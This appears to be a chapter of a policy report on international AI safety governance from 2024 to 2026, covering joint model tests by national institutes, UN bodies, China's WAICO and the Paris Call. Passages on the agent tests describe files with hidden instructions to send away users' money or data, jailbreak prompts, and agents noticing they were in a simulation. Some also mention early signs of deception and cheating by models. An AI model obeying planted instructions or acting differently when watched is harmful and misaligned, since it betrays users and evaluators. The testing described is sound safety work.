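The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The government wanted it to focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became CAISI that June. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

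The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI.

This only partly explains the new name, because the members had planned to work on testing from the start and could have done more of it under the old one. American politics probably mattered too. Vice-President Vance had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and CAISI had already dropped "safety" from its own name. A name about measurement made it easier for the US to remain a member, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting.

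### One model in three laboratories

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One consisted of primary-school maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. Only the American institute ran a third benchmark, in 14 languages, and it found that the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

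The institutes chose easy tests and a model that was already public because they wanted to compare their methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores, out of 100:

| Institute | Maths, first result | Maths, after joint debugging | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
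| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The maths benchmark has about 1,300 problems, so the first gap between the Singapore and US scores is roughly 85 problems, far more than chance would explain. The gap appeared even though both institutes put the same eight worked examples before each problem.

The three teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in their limits on output length and in how their programs read the output. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a number, and a program has to find that number in the text. If a laboratory cuts the model off too early, or its program looks for "the answer is 18" when the model has correctly written "she has 18 left", the laboratory records a mistake that the model did not make. After the teams found these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

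The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. Singapore and the UK gave the model basic instructions, while the US had it reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. If a law had required a score of 80, the model would have passed in the US and failed in the UK, even though neither institute had made an error. For dangerous abilities, the score from careful prompting usually matters more, since a determined attacker will also keep trying different prompts.

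### Ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in different languages. Every member except the US took part. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders of the exercise.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members divided the work. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. People at the institutes then judged whether the answers in their languages were relevant and avoided enabling harm.

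On average, 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

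A third model graded the same answers as a test of whether software could replace the human judges. Its grades differed from theirs on 19 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The grading model often accepted harmful answers because they began with a warning. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The answer gave practical tips and recommended getting legal advice. The grading model rated this answer acceptable, but the human judge did not.

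The institutes also ran into differences between their countries' laws. Canada, which judged the Cantonese answers, found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's work no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Shared code can't solve this problem, so countries have to decide whether to use one definition of harm or several.

### Agents

The third exercise dealt with AI agents, and again every member except the US took part. The members published the results in July 2025 alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

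Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that two agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending messages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed by refusing them. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data. To pass, the agent had to ignore that instruction without refusing the original task.

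The agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average. These rates are much lower than those in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. The rates are also low partly because an agent could fail some harmless tasks by using its tools badly. A few agents seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity, used it to apply for a social security number and wrote that such simulations should be used responsibly.

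The UK led the other half, on hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two models 119 security puzzles, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The testers started from the same settings, then changed one at a time, such as the tools available or how much text an agent could produce. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) hardly improved the agents' results.

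Making the output more random made one of the two models worse at the puzzles, but the published accounts differ on which one. Seah and colleagues name Model E, while UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F. The full report by Seah and colleagues is more credible because it includes the analysis and a plausible reason why Model F did not get worse: its other settings already limited how random its output could be.

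According to the summary, the models also encountered faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. A government that saw only the scores might therefore underestimate a model's capabilities.

### The best-practice document

The members turned some of these lessons into guidance in 2026. In February they published eight points of agreement and five open questions. One of the questions, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, is how much to reveal about tests of dangerous abilities. In July, around a meeting in Seoul, they completed their first best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is meant for evaluators who work for neither the developer nor its customers, and it recommends that they:

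1. decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure
2. choose existing benchmarks that measure it, and check that the questions are not too easy and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training
3. refine their prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another
4. begin with small trial runs, and keep full records of the model version, settings and answers
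5. read the transcripts for technical faults, cheating or signs that the model knows it is being tested, and compare automated grades with human ones

The third step prevents the common mistake of calculating the final score on the same questions used to refine the prompts. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore, 150 to refine the prompts and the remaining 46 for the final score. If the evaluator used all 200 at every stage, the prompts could end up tailored to those particular questions, and the score would be too high.

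The advice is sound, and following it would probably have exposed Singapore's scoring problem much earlier. But the document covers only tests of ability that a computer can grade. It leaves out agents, the strength of safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, how much it helps a person to do something dangerous, and how to interpret the results. These are the hardest parts of deciding whether a model has crossed one of the risk thresholds that companies promised in Seoul to set. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

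### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park also wanted a shared account of the science. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

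Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The experts had full discretion over the content, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. This discretion protects the findings from diplomatic bargaining, but it also means that no government has to accept them. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

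The 2026 edition concludes that AI has continued to improve, especially in maths, coding and working autonomously, although the best systems still fail at some simple tasks. *AI Safety* (2026) reproduces some of its key findings, including the estimate that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. By the end of 2026 leading agents often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so a yearly report quickly goes out of date.

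The report also finds that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, while methods of managing them are improving but still insufficient. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", including early signs of deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation.

The UK, China and the EU back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The US backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed. The government with the most frontier developers under its authority therefore no longer endorses the shared account of the risks, though its refusal doesn't weaken the science. Bengio also co-chairs a newer UN scientific panel, whose first report informed the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026.

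### Does technical work outlast political disagreement?

One argument for technical networks is that engineers can keep working together when their governments fall out. The Network's record gives this argument some support. All ten members have stayed, while the Trade and Technology Council stopped meeting after the change of government in Washington. The US refused to sign the Paris Statement in February 2025, but hosted the Network ten months later. The best-practice document builds on a draft by NIST and cites a joint paper by the British and American institutes on analysing test records.

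But the US took part in only the first of the three joint tests and withdrew its support for the scientific report. Its stated aims have also changed, and NIST now wants CAISI's work in the Network to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The cooperation has survived partly by becoming narrower. A government risks much less by agreeing on how to grade a maths test than it might by agreeing that a particular American model is too dangerous to release.

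Governments have done some of the more sensitive testing in pairs. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that in 2024 the American and British institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared their results. None of the Network's three joint exercises was a pre-release test of this kind.

Other pairs of countries have followed, sometimes on less sensitive matters. South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data in ordinary office tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out plans for the two countries to share testing practices and knowledge of the risks of advanced systems. The statement creates no legal rights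 or obligations, and the work depends on available resources.

### Testers without a veto

Most institutes can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) noted that the UK appeared to be leaning away from requiring developers to submit their models for testing. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. If a company refuses, or allows only a few days, an institute may have to wait until the model is released. The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem by using models that anyone could download, but the most capable models usually can't be downloaded.

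An institute that finds a serious danger can warn the company and its own government, but it generally cannot block the release. When the US restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls, which CAISI does not administer. The EU's AI Office is the main exception among the Network's members because it enforces a statute. But if it restricted a model in the EU after using tests that all ten members had developed together, the other nine would have no duty to do the same.

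## The United Nations, the G20 and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Network, so apart from the AI summits, the EU and the US discuss AI with it mainly in the UN and the G20. The UN has set up a panel of scientists and a yearly dialogue on AI, but neither can make rules. In July 2026 China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based on a treaty but seems to require very little of its members on safety.

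| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | A yearly report and shorter briefs | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | A summary by the two co-chairs | None |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Resolutions and statements | Some resolutions bind every UN member |
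| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Declarations and principles | None |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | Training, joint projects and technical standards | A treaty sets up the organisation |
| UN convention on conventional weapons | 128 parties | Protocols, which need consensus | Each protocol binds the states that accept it |

### The UN's scientific panel

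The panel and the dialogue both come from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding plan for digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The United Nations presents the panel as a way to inform international talks with the best available evidence. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, sets out the details of both bodies and limits them to non-military uses of AI. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

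The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates for the first term, which runs from February 2026 to February 2029. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the US and Paraguay voting against. Six months earlier, the US had let the resolution on the panel pass without a vote.

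The members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They presented the panel's first report in Geneva in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it covers seven fields, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. It documents links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health. It also argues that rich and poor countries differ in their capacity to influence how AI develops, not only in their access to the technology.

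The report estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling agents lag behind. At that pace, the tasks would be three to eight times as large after a year. The panel argues that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

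The co-chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. They had little choice, since the resolution calls for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". There is a good case for this restraint, because a government that dislikes a recommendation can dismiss the evidence along with it, and the US had already voted against the panel's members. But governments can also praise the report and do nothing, because it does not specify what would count as a response. The panel may get closer to policy in one of its three planned briefs, which will cover how well different instruments for governing AI work. The other two will cover the environment and child safety.

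### Doubts about the panel's independence

Two days after the panel presented its findings, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published an article in Tech Policy Press. Its title, as Tanner and colleagues list it, says that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence".

The rules offer some protection against conflicts of interest by requiring candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. But the resolution does not require these disclosures to be public or specify which interests would disqualify someone. It bars UN employees from the panel but not people who work for AI companies. The panel and the dialogue must also operate within the UN's existing resources, and the resolution encourages companies, foundations and governments to add voluntary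 contributions. These contributions must be public, which helps outsiders spot conflicts of interest but doesn't prevent them.

Governments also have influence, because they can nominate candidates and their representatives in the Assembly appoint the members. But the resolution does not give governments a right to approve the report's text. The panel's experts control its content, as experts do for the International AI Safety Report.

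The two reports raise many of the same concerns, including biological risks, cyberattacks, labour market disruption and effects on people's autonomy. Experts and officials at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues organised in July 2026 saw this as a sign that international forums were converging on a view of the risks. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the panel behind the other, and both synthesise existing research. It still has some political value, because the UN panel gives governments that had little part in the earlier report an assessment from a body they appointed.

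### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with UN ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. According to Tanner and colleagues, this was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society.

The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments therefore have no joint declaration to sign, which makes it easier for them to attend but means they leave without commitments. The US had refused to sign the Paris Statement of 2025, which supported the Dialogue, but it still sent a speaker to Geneva.

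The EU and the US stressed different things in their statements. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, emphasised the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Strickland attended at working level, whereas Viola heads a Commission department. This difference in rank fits the two governments' views of the UN's role, though the EU did not demand a treaty either.

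UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system to govern AI. He proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and a switch to renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, he also put forward a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network.

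### Capacity first or safety first

While preparing the Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months from governments and other groups. Governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access to AI) first. Most of the other groups put safety first.

People and organisations chose whether to take part, so this was not a representative survey. The two priorities also overlap. A country without engineers or computing power cannot test a model, check a company's claims or respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack, so some capacity-building improves safety. But a fund for computing power improves a country's access to AI much more than its ability to restrain a frontier developer abroad.

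The ranking helps explain why UN texts give so much space to development. Resolution 79/325 lists safe and trustworthy AI among the Dialogue's subjects, but the stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and close digital divides. Access to AI is a more pressing concern than safety for most UN members, as it is for many of the countries that joined in New Delhi.

Other UN initiatives have the same emphasis. The UN's telecommunications agency organised a new commission of about 44 members, which first met in Geneva the same week as the Dialogue. It brings together heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, and its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. At the agency's summit that week, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool methods and resources for evaluating AI models.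 China is outside the Network, so the initiative could give it another way to take part in international testing, or could lead to a second set of tests that the Network's members do not recognise.

### A mandate that may end in 2027

The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. This time the co-chairs must also consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Those understandings would be the first negotiated result of the process. They will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

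The UN General Assembly assigned the review to its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues expect it to coincide with the New York session. The Assembly's later date makes more sense because the review is supposed to use the results of the second Dialogue.

The resolution schedules no Dialogue after New York, although the panel's members serve until 2029. Some participants in the July meeting in Geneva noticed this mismatch. Several still thought the meeting had gone reasonably well, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments in poorer countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would come next. Both views fit a forum that has met once and cannot decide anything. If the Assembly lets the Dialogue lapse, the panel will lose the meeting at which it presents its report.

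### The Security Council and the G20

The Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. It is the UN body best placed to create binding rules, because the UN Charter obliges all member states to carry out the Council's decisions. In 2004, for example, it adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The Council could in principle impose a similar duty for AI models that help people make such weapons.

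A debate alone creates no duty, however, and any of the five permanent members, including the US and China, can veto a resolution. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council in September 2025 that the US rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The Council could therefore adopt only rules that both leading AI powers already wanted.

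The G20 is a less formal group of large economies with no founding treaty, and its decisions are political commitments. In June 2019 it adopted AI Principles taken from the OECD's May 2019 recommendation. This widened the text's support well beyond the OECD's members, to countries such as India, Russia and China, which is the main rival of the US in AI.

The wider agreement had limited practical effect. The principles include no test for whether an AI system is safe, and the G20 did not ask companies to report on them. The G20's innovation ministers issued a statement on 2 September 2026, while the US held the group's presidency, but such statements have no more legal force than the principles.

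### How China founded its own organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, where the US skipped the leaders' meeting. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. Guterres attended the ceremony.

The first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries joined on 30 and 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. That brought the total to 37. In November, a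 Chinese foreign ministry spokesman gave the number of founding members as 38, so one more had presumably signed by then.

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first country to do so, the foreign ministry spokesman said (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). He said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, and he invited more states to join.

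### A treaty with few safety duties

WAICO's aims include safety. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that should steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The agreement also covers the organisation's principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a report by China's state news agency.

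The agency's report lists three tasks for WAICO. The priority is capacity-building through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second task is matching countries' needs with what others can supply, including open-source AI and industrial projects. The third is supporting the UN's role in governing AI. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, which links the communications authorities of several post-Soviet countries, adds harmonising technical standards and working to make different countries' systems compatible.

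None of these accounts mentions a duty to test models, report serious incidents or hold back a dangerous system. The Chinese agency's report assures prospective members that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development or affect their cooperation with third parties, which suggests that the founders did not intend WAICO to restrain anyone.

On Abbott and colleagues' scales, WAICO has a binding founding agreement but appears to impose little obligation on safety. The agreement's legal duties can cover membership and decision-making without applying to members' AI companies, so a government's joining does not by itself subject a company's model to extra safety checks. The Network has no treaty, but its members have run three joint tests and published the results.

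WAICO could have more practical effect later through technical standards, which are usually voluntary but influence what governments buy and how companies design their products. If many developing countries adopted the same evaluation standard through WAICO, companies would have a commercial reason to meet it. The effect on AI safety would then depend largely on what China and the other members meant by "safety".

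### What China means by safety

At the Shanghai conference where Xi presented WAICO, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society spoke to people close to China's regulators. Graylin and colleagues report that the authorities are concerned mainly with information security and keeping AI-generated content within state rules, and less with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter, and several people argued that American chip restrictions leave these developers with less computing power for testing.

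This account relies largely on private conversations, and some of the people Graylin spoke to had an interest in seeing the chip restrictions lifted. There is also evidence on the other side. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm, and a leading AI safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". The same report describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that evaluate models. The evidence may differ partly because the leadership's speeches and the regulators' daily work emphasize different things.

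Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress with Beijing, but sees more hope for cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Several people in Shanghai also supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They were willing to cooperate with the US but doubted that it would honour an agreement. This doubt is the obstacle to cooperation in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

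### Rival or complement to the UN

WAICO's supporters can point out that its programme matches what governments requested before the Geneva Dialogue. Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries over five years, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa. Guterres's proposed fund would pay for similar things, so on this view the two could work together.

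Sceptics see WAICO as a rival institution through which China could set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Graylin thinks they are right about China's intentions, but that WAICO's work mostly complements the UN's. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers and join technical work on evaluation, because staying away would leave capacity-building in poorer countries to China.

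The EU would give up little by taking observer status, and its officials would learn early which standards WAICO was preparing. Its presence would also give the organisation some legitimacy. The obstacle is larger for the US, since WAICO competes directly with the American offer of chips and models that Pax Silica and the "AI sovereignty" campaign in New Delhi promoted. The US and China are courting the same countries with offers of technology, and strict safety conditions would make either offer less attractive.

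### Autonomous weapons and the slow road to law

The UN has come closest to negotiating binding AI rules on autonomous weapons, which its panel and Dialogue exclude. These weapons can select and attack targets with little or no human control. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a new protocol.

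Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the US, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a treaty and wanted states to negotiate it within a year. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the meeting's opening day.

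The UN talks ended early on 21 November after an all-night session. The parties agreed to spend up to two years developing rules, but left open whether these would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Some outlets described the result as an agreement and others as a collapse. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, is the most accurate in reporting that states made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

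The convention's consensus rule explains much of this, because a single party can block a text that most of the others support. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, notes that the new mandate keeps this rule. According to the Guardian, the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although its parties agreed on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

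The General Assembly can outvote an objector, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. Countries that want binding rules can leave the consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves. They did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and many states gave up the weapons as a result. The US, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The absence of the US and China would be more serious for a treaty on frontier AI, because nearly all the developers are based there.

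## The 2026 Paris Call and proposals for a stronger body

In 2026 several governments tried to move faster than the UN by working in smaller groups. In November, France and eight other governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with some leading AI companies. The US took part in the Paris meeting but did not sign. Canada wants a permanent international board for AI, and the EU has revived its campaign for a global pact. None of this has created a legal duty yet. The Paris Call contains a few specific promises, including one to build ways to shut models down, but it sets no level of risk at which a company would have to use them.

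### The order to Anthropic and the Évian summit

An American decision gave these efforts much of their urgency. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company complied by taking both offline on 12 June, although it did not think officials' security concern justified the order, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. The models later became available again, but foreign customers had learned that the US government could cut them off within days.

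Two days after the shutdown, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the 2008 financial crisis, as The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports. Carney, a former central bank governor, was thinking of how links between banks spread trouble from a few large ones to the rest. He thought relying on a few powerful models creates a similar danger.

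The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, that week. On 17 June they had a working lunch with more than a dozen AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta. President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw how dangerous frontier models could be, but he criticised the order as a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He urged the US not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American companies could lose value if they abruptly cut off access. He wanted the democracies' security agencies to start cooperating first, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

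Macron was asking for access as much as for safety. A government is more likely to share a dangerous model with countries whose safeguards it trusts, so common rules could be a condition of access.

Altman asked for an "international forum" that would set globally accepted standards for testing, analyse models' abilities and risks impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate. He did not ask for it to have the power to block a model. He said the companies building the most capable systems should not shape the technology's future alone. The forum would also suit OpenAI, since one set of tests is cheaper than a different set in every country.

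Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, said that the guests at the lunch had discussed several proposals for governing AI together. He summarized the result by saying, "I think the consensus was we need something."

### The September call for an international institution

The Paris Call cites five earlier efforts, none of which created binding rules: the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting, the Security Council's debate of September 2026 and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission had issued the last of these on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, they ask:

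- companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access
- governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents
- UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of ability

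The last request is the most ambitious. An institution with those tasks could take up the question of when a model becomes too dangerous to release, which ministers left unanswered after Seoul. But the leaders only want states to "explore" such an institution. They also call for "mandatory" testing, but they ask companies to include it in their own protocols and do not promise laws requiring it.

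Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* lists the US, China, France, the UK, Japan, India and South Korea among the countries missing at the launch. It warns against reading a missing signature as opposition, and France, the UK and Japan signed the Paris Call seven weeks later. The US, by contrast, was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

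### Who signed in Paris

Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many of them by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

Accounts of who signed differ because the list was still growing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and says the declaration was open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands published a list the next morning that adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, so nine is the better figure.

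The list of companies is less certain. The Canadian and Dutch lists both include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Sakana AI of Japan, which may have withdrawn or been left off the Dutch list by mistake. The Canadian page also names four research and civil society groups as signatories: Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

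US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the US did not sign. Stanciuc reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI and Amazon are not listed as signatories or non-signatories. Google and Meta had sent executives to Évian and signed Trump's accord at the White House in September, so they do not object to every safety pledge. Under the Paris text, companies should follow standards set or recognised by national authorities, while the White House accord lets them design their own controls. This difference may have put Google and Meta off, although OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

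The EU is not on either list, although Commission President von der Leyen had signed the September call. The leaders of Germany and Spain had also signed it, but their countries are missing from the Paris Call too. Slow procedures are unlikely to explain the EU's absence, because its member states took less than two days to approve another non-binding declaration, from the Paris summit of February 2025.

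Macron wrote on X that the meeting had obtained commitments "from everyone" on evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. This was an overstatement, because the United States, which has the most frontier developers, joined the discussion but did not sign anything.

### Which promises are firm

The table separates what the signatories "commit" or "agree" to do from what they only "recognise", "acknowledge" or "affirm". None of it is binding, but a government or company is easier to criticise if it breaks a promise in the middle column.

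| Subject | What they commit or agree to do | What they only recognise, acknowledge or affirm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework, publish non-sensitive results and create a public repository | The role of the Network and similar bodies |
| Accountability | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | That everyone involved in AI bears responsibility, and that laws should clarify who answers for large-scale damage |
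| Duties of developers | Disclose models' abilities, limits and known risks; build shutdown mechanisms; work on clear internal governance | The danger of people removing safeguards; the importance of constant monitoring and internal red-teaming |
| Incidents | Share information, report, and set up early warning | The value of classifying incidents in the same way, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help |
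| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure and confidential channels | – |

#### Common evaluation and published results

The signatories want the common evaluation framework to cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. The text from France's February 2025 summit mentioned none of these risks. The signatories also want shared standards and tools that keep up with the models, and they expect the Network to help make results comparable and accessible to more countries.

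The agreement to publish results in a standard format could be the most useful part of the declaration, because companies now describe their tests so differently that outsiders can rarely compare two models. The repository "could" hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. But the agreement covers only "non-sensitive" findings, and the text doesn't define the term or appoint anyone to apply it. Results on weapons and hacking are the most likely to stay secret, and they also matter most for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

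#### Accountability and shutdown

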